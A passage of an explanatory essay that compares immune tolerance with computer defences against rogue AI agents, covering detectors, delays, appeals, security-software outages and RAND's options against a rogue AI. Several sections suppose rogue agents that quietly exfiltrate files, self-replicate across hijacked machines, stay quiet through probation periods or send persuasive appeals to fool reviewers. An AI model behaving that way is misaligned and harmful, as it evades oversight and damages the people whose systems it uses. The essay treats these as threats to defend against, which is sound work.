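| Defence | False alarms per day |
|---|---|
| Detectors alone | 74 |
| With a threshold of ten matches | 8 |
| With the threshold and human confirmation | 4 |

With the threshold in place, the system still detected all eight attacks in a separate test. Seven were recordings of real attacks on the network, and the researchers simulated the eighth.

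The improvement is impressive, but it depended on the kind of traffic. Each new legitimate connection in the test week occurred only four times on average, so most never reached the threshold. A legitimate new habit that an agent repeats 50 times a day would reach it easily, even though repeated matches by one detector are not independent evidence. Most of the real attacks were probes, which produce many connections, but a rogue agent that needs only one connection to steal a file might never trigger an alarm. The researchers had also removed web and file servers from the data, because these constantly communicate with new computers and have no stable normal behaviour.

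The last reduction, from eight false alarms to four, assumes that the person never confirmed a false alarm, which the researchers did not test with real operators. A defence that has to stop a fast-moving agent also could not wait a day, though people could still review its actions afterwards and decide which detectors to keep.

### The dendritic cell algorithm

Computer scientists turned to the danger model because negative selection raised too many false alarms and needed too many detectors. From 2004, Aickelin led the Danger Project, in which computer scientists and immunologists worked together for four years. One result was the dendritic cell algorithm, which looks for programs that are active when a computer shows signs of trouble.

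A simplified version of the algorithm works as follows. Many artificial cells each record which programs are running, along with one measure of danger and one of safety. A burst of network errors might count as danger, and steady traffic as safety. At each step, a cell calculates

score = danger − 2 × safety

and adds it to a running total. After collecting enough data, the cell labels every program it recorded as dangerous if the total is above zero and as safe otherwise. If a cell takes three readings with danger values of 6, 5 and 1 and safety values of 1, 2 and 2, its scores are 4, 1 and −3. The total is 2, so it labels the programs dangerous. If 15 of the 20 cells that recorded a program call it dangerous, the program's final score is 0.75.

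The cells collect data for different lengths of time, so a harmless program that happens to run during one attack should get mixed labels. A program that always becomes active during an attack, such as a recovery tool, may still get a high score. Similarly, a dendritic cell can present a healthy protein together with a microbe's.

Greensmith and colleagues report that researchers have used the dendritic cell algorithm to detect port scans (searches for open connections on a computer), insider attacks and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). They say it often performed well and raised few false alarms. Greensmith and Aickelin helped invent the algorithm, so independent analysis is especially useful. In *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm* (2009), Stibor and colleagues showed that its signal-processing step is a collection of linear classifiers, which add up weighted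 inputs and compare the total with a threshold. The classifiers' boundaries are parallel, so using many of them adds little flexibility.

The dendritic cell algorithm calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, which limits the patterns it can recognise. Suppose large data transfers are normal during a scheduled backup and suspicious at other times, while the reverse is true of small transfers. No weighted sum of "large transfer" and "backup scheduled" can separate the normal cases from the suspicious ones. Looking for harm may still be useful, but a defence can calculate a weighted sum without artificial dendritic cells. Someone also has to decide which measurements indicate danger, and this decision probably affects the results more than the algorithm does.

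### The cost of waiting for damage

Waiting for a second signal reduces false alarms, but it also lets some rogue agents continue and gives others more time before they are stopped. This can do great harm at the hypothetical company with a million sessions, where missing a rogue session is 10,000 times as harmful as wrongly stopping a legitimate one. The company's detector catches, on average, 9.9 of 10 rogue sessions and wrongly stops about 1,000 legitimate ones.

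Suppose the company now waits for a sign of damage, which appears in 1% of the wrongly flagged sessions and 80% of the correctly flagged ones. Wrongful stops fall from 1,000 to 10, which saves 990F. But the company misses about two more rogue sessions, which costs about 19,800F. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the sign appeared in more than 99% of the correctly flagged sessions. Even if it appeared in all of them, the saving would disappear if 1% of the harm from each session occurred during the wait.

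If a missed session caused only 100 times as much loss as a wrongful stop, requiring the same second signal would add 198F in losses and prevent 990F. Waiting for damage therefore makes more sense against frequent, minor threats than against rare, catastrophic ones. The body can often tolerate the delay because it can repair a few damaged cells, but a company can't retrieve a secret once an agent has published it.

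The company could reduce the damage done while it waits by using signs that appear before serious harm. It might place a fake password where no legitimate task would need it and treat any attempt to use it as the second sign. It could also slow a suspicious program while waiting for more evidence.

A patient rogue agent may give no sign of harm at all. Schrom and colleagues compare spyware, which steals data over a long period, to cytomegalovirus, which stays dormant between periods of activity. Both benefit from keeping their host working. An agent that quietly copies files or collects passwords for later use would also have good reason to avoid visible damage.

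Waiting for a second sign of harm can also weaken the defence. *Biomechanics of T Cell Dysfunctions in Chronic Diseases* describes how tumours often provide little costimulation and many inhibitory signals, which makes T cells that recognise the cancer unresponsive (anergic). Similarly, Hofmeyr and Forrest's system destroys a detector that correctly flags a quiet intruder if nobody notices anything wrong within a day. An operator could instead keep such detectors at a higher threshold and delete them only after someone has checked a sample of their alarms. This would take staff time, but a day without a reply would no longer count as proof that an agent is harmless.

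## Suppressing, delaying and reversing a response

Deletion in the thymus and the need for a second signal both make an attack on the self less likely. Once an attack has begun, the body needs other ways to restrain and end it, including regulatory T cells, which suppress other immune cells. A computer defence can similarly slow, contain or undo its own responses, though this may give a real rogue agent more time.

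### Regulatory T cells

In the 1970s immunologists suspected that some T cells hold others back, and called them suppressor T cells. The idea soon fell into disrepute because researchers had no reliable way to tell these cells from other T cells, and had linked the suppression to a stretch of mouse DNA that turned out not to exist. In *Immune tolerance*, the Nobel committee's scientific background to the 2025 medicine prize, Karlsson Hedestam and Kämpe (2025) write that some of the abandoned results were probably correct.

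In 1969 two Japanese researchers reported removing the thymus from mice three days after birth. They expected this to weaken the immune system, but the mice developed autoimmune diseases. In the early 1980s Shimon Sakaguchi injected mice like these with T cells from healthy, genetically identical mice, and the injections protected them. Healthy mice therefore seemed to have T cells that prevent autoimmunity.

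Sakaguchi needed more than a decade to identify these cells. In 1995 his group took helper T cells from healthy mice, removed those carrying the protein CD25, and injected the rest into mice that had no thymus. The recipients' immune systems attacked the thyroid, stomach, adrenal glands, joints and insulin-making tissue. Adding the removed cells back prevented this, but only if it was done within a limited time after the first injection.

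CD25 is part of the receptor for IL-2, the cytokine that T cells need to multiply. Regulatory T cells suppress their neighbours partly by taking up IL-2 before the neighbours can use it. If T cells attack only when enough of them have released IL-2, as the quorum model proposes, this uptake should raise the number needed for an attack. Regulatory T cells also release suppressive cytokines and act on other cells by direct contact.

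Scientists found the gene behind these cells by studying a strain of sick mice. In the 1940s, researchers in Tennessee noticed that some of their male mice had scaly skin and swollen spleens and died within weeks. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell later traced the disease of these "scurfy" mice to a region of the X chromosome with about 20 genes. The mutation was in the last gene they checked, which nobody had described before. They named it *Foxp3*, and showed that adding a working copy saved the male mice.

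In 2001 Brunkow, Ramsdell and their collaborators found that mutations in the human version, *FOXP3*, cause the rare disease IPEX. In boys with IPEX, the immune system attacks several organs, and the disease is fatal without a stem cell transplant. Two years later Sakaguchi's group showed that *Foxp3* can turn ordinary helper T cells into regulatory ones, and Ramsdell's group found that scurfy mice have no regulatory T cells. Brunkow, Ramsdell and Sakaguchi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

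Scurfy mice and boys with IPEX presumably still delete many self-reactive T cells in the thymus, and their remaining T cells still need costimulation, but these two safeguards are not enough to keep them alive. Regulatory T cells also calm the immune system after it has eliminated an invader (Fernholm, 2025, *They understood how the immune system is kept in check*).

### Cancer drugs that remove brakes

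The same brakes can protect a tumour. Many tumours attract large numbers of regulatory T cells, and T cells also carry their own inhibitory receptors, including CTLA-4 and PD-1. CTLA-4 binds the same CD80 and CD86 molecules that supply costimulation, but it restrains the T cell. Drugs called checkpoint inhibitors block these receptors. Ipilimumab blocks CTLA-4 and nivolumab blocks PD-1, so a trial that compares one drug with both shows the effect of removing a second brake.

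CheckMate 067, one such trial, randomly assigned 945 patients with advanced, previously untreated melanoma (a skin cancer) to nivolumab, ipilimumab or both. Placebos kept patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. *Long-Term Outcomes With Nivolumab Plus Ipilimumab or Nivolumab Alone Versus Ipilimumab* (Wolchok, Chiarion-Sileni and colleagues, 2021) reports survival after at least six and a half years. The rates of severe or life-threatening side effects come from *Long-Term Survival, Quality of Life, and Psychosocial Outcomes in Advanced Melanoma Patients*.

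| | Both drugs | Nivolumab alone | Ipilimumab alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median survival | 72.1 months | 36.9 months | 19.9 months |
| Alive after 6.5 years | 49% | 42% | 23% |
| Severe side effects of treatment | 59.1% | 22.4% | 27.7% |

For every 100 patients, both drugs together resulted in about 7 more survivors than nivolumab alone, and about 37 more patients with severe side effects. The survival gap was still present after ten years, when 43% of patients on both drugs and 37% of those on nivolumab alone were alive, according to *Cancer survivorship in malignant melanoma*.

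These differences are less certain than they look because the researchers did not design the trial to compare the two drugs with nivolumab alone, and patients given both drugs together received less nivolumab in each of their first four doses. The side-effect figures cover every severe problem that doctors attributed to treatment, some of which may not have been immune attacks. All three groups had at least one brake removed, so the trial can't show how much harm the brakes prevent in total.

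Many patients would still accept the second drug, because M, the harm from missing the threat, is so large for them. Wolchok and colleagues note that median survival with advanced melanoma had been about 8 months a decade earlier. For a healthy person, the harm from the same drugs would far outweigh any benefit. An operator might likewise loosen a defence's brakes after confirming a dangerous rogue agent, but should tighten them again afterwards, much as patients in the trial received only four doses of ipilimumab.

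More harm to the self does not always bring more protection. Patients on ipilimumab alone had more severe side effects than patients on nivolumab alone, and far fewer of them survived. The effect depends on which brake is removed, and an operator can determine it only by measuring both the threats caught and the harm done.

### How pH slows a suspicious program

A defence can also limit the harm from its mistakes by starting with a mild response. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes a modified version of Linux that slows suspicious programs. It is called pH, for process homeostasis, after the way a body keeps its internal state stable through constant small corrections. Commercial security products of the time could already kill programs and cut connections, but operators could not use these features widely because a mistake did too much damage.

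pH monitors system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. For each program, it learns which calls normally come one, two, three, four and five places before each other call. In one sample sequence, the program closes a file directly after loading part of it into memory. If the program later closed a file directly after opening it, that pair would be new, and pH would mark the call as anomalous.

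pH then counts the anomalous calls, n, among the program's last 128. If n is above zero, every call the program makes has to wait, including normal calls. The wait is

delay = c × 2ⁿ

where c is a constant that the operator chooses. Somayaji and Forrest set c to 0.04 seconds in their tests. If several anomalies come close together, they all stay in the count for roughly the next 128 calls, so the total delay is much longer than the delay to one call.

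| Anomalies in the last 128 calls | Delay per call | Total delay over 128 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 0.64 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 8 | 10 seconds | 22 minutes |
| 12 | 2.7 minutes | 5.8 hours |
| 16 | 44 minutes | 3.9 days |

Long delays make network connections time out, which in effect stops the program. pH can also block a program from launching another once its anomaly count passes a set limit.

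pH keeps learning because a program's legitimate behaviour can change. It updates a program's profile when new pairs have become rare. It also accepts a program's recent behaviour as normal after a set number of scattered anomalies. Somayaji and Forrest recommend setting this number to at least 20 on an established system, because a lower number might let pH learn an attack as normal. To avoid the same problem, pH discards the new training data if more than 12 of the last 128 calls are anomalous.

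### What happened in the tests

Somayaji and Forrest tried three attacks that give an intruder full control of a computer. The first two targeted a remote-login program, one through a secret password built into it and the other through a programming error. They produced only five and four anomalies, respectively, so the delays were short. Both intruders got in, though their connections were slow. Blocking the login program from launching other programs stopped both attacks.

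The third attack used a mail program to exploit a flaw in Linux itself. Refusing to launch programs had no effect, because the attack did not need the mail program to launch anything with special privileges. But one of the mail program's processes produced 47 anomalies, and the resulting delays lasted at least two hours. Neither response alone would have stopped all three attacks.

With delays switched off, monitoring slowed programs only slightly. Building the Linux kernel, a long and demanding job, took 4% longer, and a video game ran at practically the same speed.

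When the researchers ran pH on their own computers with delays switched on, simple programs that always do the same job, such as the mail program, settled down within a day or two. Small clocks and battery monitors were slower to settle. Because they make many repetitive calls, pH treated its record of their normal behaviour as complete early on, and then slowed them when the user moved a window. They took a few days to recover, and the researchers repeatedly had to tell pH to accept the new behaviour.

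The worst problems came from the program that controls the display. Delaying it could freeze the user's session or leave the video hardware in an inconsistent state. Starting and stopping the program a few times during training avoided most of these problems. pH never gathered a stable profile of large programs such as web browsers, so they rarely had such problems but were also left unprotected.

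Somayaji and Forrest describe these false alarms but don't count them, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate from their tests. The tests do show that a small delay to one program can do a lot of harm if many other programs depend on it.

### Why delay makes a mistake cheaper

Killing a legitimate program may lose unsaved work, and someone has to restart the program. If pH delays it because of one odd system call, it loses about ten seconds and carries on. Only a program that keeps behaving oddly waits for hours, so the harm from the response grows with the evidence that the response is needed.

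A response that stops a fraction e of threats is justified once the probability that a program is a threat exceeds F / (F + eM), where F is the harm from applying the response to a legitimate program and M is the harm from missing a threat. If missing a threat does 99 times as much harm as killing a legitimate program, and killing always works, the defence should kill a program once it is 1% likely to be a threat. If delaying a legitimate program does only a hundredth as much harm as killing it, and a delay prevents half the damage from a threat, the defence should delay a program once it is about 0.02% likely to be a threat, a threshold about fifty times lower.

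A defence could delay an AI agent's tool calls in the same way. The delays would greatly slow an agent that has to copy a million files, but would barely affect a legitimate agent that makes one unusual request. Delay works badly against an agent that needs only one action, such as publishing a password. Such an action should require approval, even if the agent has looked normal until then.

### Deciding when a response ends

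pH's delays fade as the anomalies drop out of the last 128 calls. A block on a network address or an account has no such built-in end, so somebody has to define one. Slips, an intrusion-detection program for networks whose designers are rebuilding it on immunological lines, has an explicit rule.

Slips divides each computer's traffic into time windows, typically an hour long. After blocking a computer, Slips keeps recording alerts about it. When the alerts stop, the computer must complete one full probation window without causing another. Slips then unblocks it in the second window after the last block. With one-hour windows, a wrongly blocked computer that causes no more alerts should be unblocked in roughly one to two hours.

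In the documentation, stronger responses also require stronger evidence. One sign of an attack technique leads only to a block in the local firewall. Isolating the computer from the rest of the local network requires a second, independent sign, such as a change in the computer's usual behaviour. A companion Slips document describes long-lasting restrictions without fresh evidence as a failure comparable to chronic inflammation.

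Ending a block after a quiet period has two weaknesses. A rogue agent can stay quiet for two hours and then resume. A legitimate agent may never complete its probation, because software often retries failed requests and each retry can trigger the same mistaken alert. Something similar happened in the tests of pH. When pH blocked the attacked login program from launching another program, the attack code kept trying, and each attempt added three anomalies to the count. A defence should therefore discount alerts caused by its own response, or use a different detector to decide whether to release the agent.

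### Isolation and expiry for AI agents

A defensive AI can't undo the deletion of an agent. It can often get most of the protection by suspending the agent, cutting off its network access and disabling its credentials, while keeping its memory and files. The agent can then continue from where it stopped if it turns out to be legitimate, and investigators still have the evidence if it is rogue. The saved copy has to stay somewhere it can't run. A job interrupted halfway may still need repair, for example if a payment has left one account but not reached the other.

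Blocks should also expire unless new evidence justifies renewing them. Suppose the hypothetical company hosts its million sessions every day and wrongly blocks an account in about 1,000 of them. If the blocks are permanent and each hits a different account, about 30,000 legitimate accounts will be blocked after a month. If each block lasts two hours and the mistakes are spread evenly over the day, only about 83 will be blocked at any moment.

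Letting blocks expire frees rogue agents as well as wrongly blocked ones. The company's detector catches 9.9 rogue sessions a day, and releasing them all could do as much harm as 99,000 wrongful stops. Instead of ending completely, a block could change to limited access. After two hours, the agent might be able to read files again but need someone's approval to send or delete any until a person or a second detector has checked the agent. The most suspicious cases should get that check before the block expires.

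Planned exceptions can prevent some mistakes. The Slips documents recommend maintenance windows, during which a defence holds back certain responses but continues to observe. A company could open one for an agent restoring files after a disaster. These exceptions have to be visible and easy to check afterwards, since a forgotten one leaves a gap in the defence.

### A way to appeal

pH includes a command that cancels a program's delay and clears its recent count of anomalies. Only the computer's administrator can use it. That works on a personal computer, where the administrator is usually the person whose program has frozen. It works much less well when a large company suspends a customer's agent, because the person who knows that the agent is legitimate has no access to the command.

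An appeal lets the owner of a wrongly suspended agent reach someone who can reverse the suspension. The agent may be unable to complain, so the defence has to notify the owner and say which action caused the suspension. The owner needs a way to appeal that works while the account is blocked. Someone other than the original detector should decide the appeal, since the detector would probably repeat its mistake. The decision also needs a deadline, because a business whose agent processes orders could fail while it waits.

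Reviewing only appeals also saves work. Reviewing all of the company's roughly 1,010 daily stops at five minutes each would take 84 hours, a full working day for about eleven people. Owners who know their agents are legitimate can point reviewers to many of the mistakes. Other owners will not notice the suspension or will give up, so reviewers should also check a random sample of stops that nobody appealed.

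A rogue agent may also appeal, and may write very persuasively, so the reviewer should rely on evidence that the agent can't produce itself, such as a call to the person who supposedly gave it the task. When an appeal succeeds, the operator should add the agent's actions to its collection of normal behaviour so the defence doesn't stop the next agent for the same reason.

### When a day's wait is too long

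All these brakes take time, and a rogue agent might use it to copy itself. If the number of copies doubles every d hours, then after a wait of t hours it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d)

If a population of rogue AI copies doubled every six hours, a rate chosen only for illustration, a one-hour wait for review would let it grow by about 12%. A one-day wait would allow four doublings and multiply the population by 16. A three-day wait over a long weekend would multiply it by 4,096, if the copies could find enough computers to run on.

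The speed of the review therefore matters much more than whether there is one. Suppose an agent is 1% likely to be rogue, and m is the harm its current copies would do if it is. If harm grows in proportion to the number of copies, waiting a day adds 15m when the agent is rogue, or 0.15m on average. Stopping the agent immediately does an average of 0.99F of harm through wrongful stops. Waiting a day for a review that is always right is therefore better only if m is less than about 6.6F, while waiting an hour is better if m is less than about 800F.

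If an agent's copies doubled every ten minutes, an hour's wait would multiply them by 64, and human review would almost always be too slow. That is a strong argument for letting a defensive AI contain a suspected agent without asking anyone first, but a much weaker one for letting it delete the agent, because a fully contained agent can't multiply while people decide what to do with it.

Containment may be incomplete. If the copies double every six hours, a defence that isolates 90% of them leaves 10% free to multiply by 16 in a day, by which time there will be 1.6 times as many free copies as there were at the start. It has to isolate about 94% for the number after a day to be no higher than at the start. Slowing the remaining copies would also help. If delays stretched the doubling time to a day, the free population would only double during the day-long review.

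## When the response does more harm than the threat

Delays and appeals mostly limit the damage from mistaken attacks. A defence can also do great damage when it identifies a threat correctly, because the threat may be inside something the defence is supposed to protect. The body harms itself this way in hepatitis B and sepsis. Security software has done similar harm, and has sometimes disabled the computers it protects without detecting any threat.

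### Liver damage in hepatitis B

The hepatitis B virus copies itself inside liver cells but does them little direct harm. Much of the injury comes from killer T cells, which correctly target infected cells but, by killing them, destroy liver tissue the patient needs.

In the early 1990s, Francis Chisari's group in California studied mice whose liver cells carried genes from the hepatitis B virus. The mice tolerated the viral proteins and had healthy livers, but they developed hepatitis when the researchers injected killer T cells that recognised one of those proteins. The injected T cells killed only a few liver cells. They also released signals that drew in other immune cells, which could not recognise the virus but caused most of the damage. Dying liver cells release signals that attract still more immune cells, which cause further damage.

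Most adults who catch hepatitis B have a strong immune response and clear the virus within months, but babies infected at birth usually don't. They may carry large amounts of virus for years with little liver damage, because their T cells barely respond. In many of them, the T cells later start killing infected cells, but not enough of them to eliminate the virus. The liver regrows, the virus infects the new cells, and the T cells kill those too. Over decades, this cycle scars the liver and can lead to cancer.

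T cells can also remove much of the virus without killing the cell, by releasing cytokines that stop the virus from copying itself. In infected chimpanzees, Chisari's group found that most of the viral DNA had disappeared from the liver before the worst of the liver damage.

### Sepsis

At the site of a small infection, cytokines widen nearby blood vessels and make them leak, which helps immune cells reach the microbes. Schrom and colleagues explain that when too many sites are infected, cytokines can build up in the bloodstream and cause septic shock. Blood vessels widen and leak throughout the body, blood pressure falls, and organs run short of oxygen. Damaged cells in the organs then release substances that trigger the release of more cytokines.

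A simple sum describes the loop in both diseases. If each unit of damage provokes a response that causes r further units, one unit of initial damage leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the total is 2. If r is 0.9, the total is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. If r is 1 or more, the damage keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. A response can therefore seem well controlled and become dangerous after a small increase in r. Drugs that block a single cytokine have mostly failed to save lives in trials on sepsis patients, perhaps because the loop runs through many signals at once.

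Computer networks can have loops like this. When a defence isolates a server, the programs that depend on it may repeat their failed requests thousands of times. If the defence flags this burst of traffic as suspicious, it may also isolate the machines running those programs.

### Welchia, a worm that removed another worm

On 11 August 2003 a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) called Blaster began to spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch in July, but Blaster still infected more than 100,000 computers in its first week. A week after Blaster appeared, someone released a second worm, Welchia, also called Nachi, to remove it.

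Welchia broke in through the same flaw as Blaster or through another one in Microsoft's web server software. According to a statement from the security company Symantec, published by ITWeb, Welchia deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It found new targets by sending pings, short messages that check whether a machine is online.

Welchia's pings did much of the harm. Theresa Rowe (2003), who ran technology services at Oakland University in Michigan, told other universities that the pings had "effectively stopped all traffic" on her network, which was also affected by a power cut. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warns that Welchia also installed the patch improperly, which could leave the computer vulnerable and interfere with installing the real patch.

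In September 2003 the Welchia worm reached the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants against lists of suspects. *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* quotes a spokesperson who said the worm had slowed communications "to a crawl" but had not damaged the system. The department cut communications between its domestic and overseas offices while it cleaned the network, so some of the disruption came from its own response. Enterprise Systems Journal's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) reports that no one could get a US visa anywhere during the outage. The Associated Press reported that the outage lasted a few hours and called it "not a major problem".

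Welchia infected hundreds of thousands of computers, according to the journal, and may have infected more than Blaster did. To remove Welchia, Microsoft told users to turn on a firewall, delete an entry left by the improper patch, install the proper patches and run a removal tool. People whose computers kept restarting had to unplug the network cable first.

Welchia's benefits are doubtful. Blaster's activity had been halving about every 12 hours and had levelled off before Welchia appeared, so the fastest part of the outbreak was already over. A year later, Blaster was still active in roughly 90,000 small networks. Welchia's author did at least program the worm to delete itself at the start of 2004.

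### Antivirus updates that attacked Windows and each other

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update to its virus descriptions. On one version of Windows XP, the update made McAfee's software mistake svchost.exe, a file that runs many of Windows' background services, for a virus (US-CERT, *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues*, 2010). Microsoft (2010) warned that quarantining this file would make the computer restart repeatedly. Other computers stayed on but lost their network connection, according to Krebs on Security (2010), and within hours a McAfee support forum thread about the problem had more than 27,000 views.

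Many companies used a McAfee tool that updated all their computers from one place. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reports that this tool seems to have spread the faulty update faster, and that it could not deliver the correction because the affected computers were offline. In repair instructions that the television station 6abc reproduced in *McAfee issues manual fix*, McAfee told users not to restart an affected computer until they had followed the repair steps, which included a tool that restored svchost.exe.

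McAfee tested its updates, but the test environment hid the fault. The blog 404 Tech Support reports the company's explanation that an engineer had changed the environment to match a government customer's, and nobody had changed it back.

A similar error in September 2012 disabled the defence itself. An update from Sophos, another antivirus company, caused its software to detect a non-existent threat, Shh/Updater-B, in a range of harmless programs. Sophos (2012) admitted that many of the detections were of its own code. According to an administrator's account in MySysadminTips' *Sophos antivirus false-positive SHH/Updater-B*, the software also flagged the updaters of Adobe Reader and Foxit Reader, and quarantined or deleted some of the files it flagged.

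Sophos released a correction at 21:32 the same day, but the administrator found that most affected computers could no longer download it because the error had also disabled Sophos's own updater. The Register (2012) quotes a reader who said home users could fix this by switching off the scanner, updating it and switching it back on. These steps are quick, but repeating them on thousands of computers is slow. Almost two months later, Toronto Metropolitan University told staff in its *Update to the Sophos Anti-Virus issue* (2012) that some of its computers had still not recovered. The Sophos error resembles APS-1, the inherited autoimmune disease in which many patients make antibodies against their own cytokines.

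### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends the software small files of rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new rules meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques (CrowdStrike, *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*, 2024).

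CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to rules covering communication between Windows programs. The rules' definition listed 21 pieces of information about each event, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never had to look it up. When one of the new rules required a particular value, the software tried to read the missing 21st item, read memory beyond the end of its list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's program for checking new rules missed the problem because it also assumed that there would be 21 items.

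Falcon malfunctioned without mistaking anything for a threat, so measuring its false-positive rate would not have revealed the danger.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rules 78 minutes after releasing them, and computers that came online later had no problem (SiliconANGLE, 2024). By then the update had affected about 8.5 million computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) says this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but that many of them ran critical services. Some computers crashed too quickly to download the correction, and CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave their owners a workaround. If each of the 8.5 million computers had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours. After ten days, the number of computers online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

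On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare had a failure that combined a malfunction with false positives. The company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether visitors to its customers' websites are bots. A database change put duplicate entries into a file that the model needs, doubling the file's size. Cloudflare's systems then sent the file to machines throughout its network. The file now exceeded the fixed size limit in the program that read it, so the program crashed and visitors to many websites saw only error pages.

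Some customers still used older Cloudflare software, which kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero. Low scores indicate bots, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away ordinary people. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a large outside attack. They replaced the file with an earlier version about three hours after the trouble began. Until then, most customers could not log in to the control panel to change their settings, because its login page relied on Cloudflare's own bot test.

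### What makes one mistake spread

Security software needs a lot of power over a computer to stop malware, so its faults can disable the computer. CrowdStrike says it starts its kernel software early to catch malware that also starts early. It plans to move more functions out of the kernel as Windows allows. An AI defence could be less dangerous if the model that judges agents could only request an action, and a small, well-tested program carried it out within fixed limits.

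When every machine runs the same security product, one faulty update can disable them all at once. Suppose each product has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an update that disables every machine it runs on. A hospital that uses one product faces a total failure about once in 1,000 years. If it divides its machines equally among ten unrelated products, it will lose a tenth of them about once a century but almost never all of them together. The average number of disabled machines is the same, but a hospital can probably work around losing a tenth of its computers, whereas it can't work around losing all of them.

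Running ten products is expensive and gives attackers ten sets of flaws to look for. Schrom and colleagues note that economic and practical pressures favour standard technology, whereas the immune system varies its defences at many levels. Ten AI defences or ten monitors built on the same model could share its faults.

CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of computers first and waits before sending them to more. If it had sent the faulty rules to 1% of the affected machines and noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But waiting also gives an attack more time to spread. The Blaster worm initially doubled about every nine minutes, so it could grow about a hundredfold in an hour. An operator might sensibly accept a fast, lightly tested update during an outbreak like that, but CrowdStrike's July update was routine.

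Engineers corrected the faulty updates within hours, but the updates had left many computers unable to receive the corrections, which caused the longest delays. A defence should therefore have a recovery route that it can't block. For example, a small separate program could restore the previous rules whenever a computer crashes twice soon after an update. This program would have to be simple, because it would need at least as much control over the computer as the defence it repairs.

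### RAND's options against a rogue AI

Proposals for fighting a rogue AI would reproduce these conditions on a much larger scale. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines measures the United States could take alone and at short notice against a hypothetical AI that has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He describes how these measures would harm bystanders but does not estimate deaths or costs.

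The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. It would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Vermeer expects "massive collateral damage", especially to electricity supplies, and considers the effect on the AI highly uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse about tenfold, so the data centres running the AI might survive while people lost electricity.

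Shutting down the internet would cause "massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being", depending on which services failed and for how long. One method is to disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine based in the US. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly, so losing website names would affect people much more than the AI. Another method is to disconnect the exchanges and undersea cables that carry most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, so traffic would take other routes.

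Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. As Vermeer points out, people would then have to organise its removal without the internet. The defence would have damaged its own means of repair, as happened in the Sophos case.

Vermeer also considers "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves across the world's computers and use up the processing power a rogue AI needs. They would also leave less processing power for the computers' owners, much as Welchia used up network capacity. He would ideally include a way to switch the programs off, but treats this as optional because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

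His other tool is the hunter/killer AI. A hunter under tight human control might be too constrained to beat a rogue AI that has no such limits. But the hunter's operators could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

A measure like the pulse does its damage whether or not the threat is real, so a threshold based only on the harm from false alarms is too low. Let p be the probability that the AI will cause a catastrophe if nobody stops it, e the probability that the measure would stop it, L the loss from the catastrophe, and C the collateral damage. The measure is worthwhile only if

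p × e × L > C

If p is 50% and e is 10%, the collateral damage has to be less than 5% of the loss from the catastrophe. The true limit is lower, because a failed pulse would leave people with less electricity and fewer communications for fighting the AI. Vermeer thinks the pulse is probably not viable, and that local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre would probably be better where officials can identify specific targets.

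### Rogue agents on hijacked machines

A rogue AI that steals computing power runs on machines that other people need. A hijacked hospital server resembles a liver cell infected with hepatitis B, because the intruder may do little direct harm to its host, which it uses mainly as a place to run and multiply. A defence that wipes the server removes the rogue agent, but also the hospital's records system.

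A weak response can itself do more damage than a strong one. Suppose rogue agents have hijacked 10,000 machines. Each day a defence wipes some of the hijacked machines, and then the surviving agents double in number by copying themselves to other machines. Owners restore the wiped machines within a day but don't fix the flaw that let the agents in.

| Share of hijacked machines wiped each day | Machines wiped in 30 days | Machines still hijacked after 30 days |
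|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150,000 | 10,000 |
| 60% | about 30,000 | about 12 |
| 75% | about 15,000 | fewer than 1 |
| 90% | about 11,250 | fewer than 1 |

At 50%, the defence does damage equal to 15 times the number of machines hijacked at the start and achieves nothing lasting. This is like chronic hepatitis B, in which T cells keep killing liver cells without eliminating the virus. A defence that can't remove rogue agents faster than they spread should slow their spread, for example by closing the flaw, before it starts wiping machines.

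A defence system could also try to remove a rogue AI while leaving the machine running, much as T cells release cytokines that suppress a virus inside a cell without killing the cell. But some of the AI might remain. People who recover from hepatitis B usually keep some viral DNA in their liver, and the infection can return if drugs weaken their immune system. Microsoft's advice on Welchia, a worm from 2003, mentions a similar problem. Removal tools existed, but security practice favoured completely reinstalling a compromised computer in case backdoors remained. A rogue AI could probably hide much better than Welchia.

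For a server that patients depend on, the defence could cut the agent's outside connections, keep the hospital's programs running, and wipe the machine once a replacement is ready. This works only if the defence can separate the agent's connections from the hospital's. If it can't, someone has to decide whether the risk of further spread outweighs the harm of taking the server offline.

### Two defences that mistake each other for attackers

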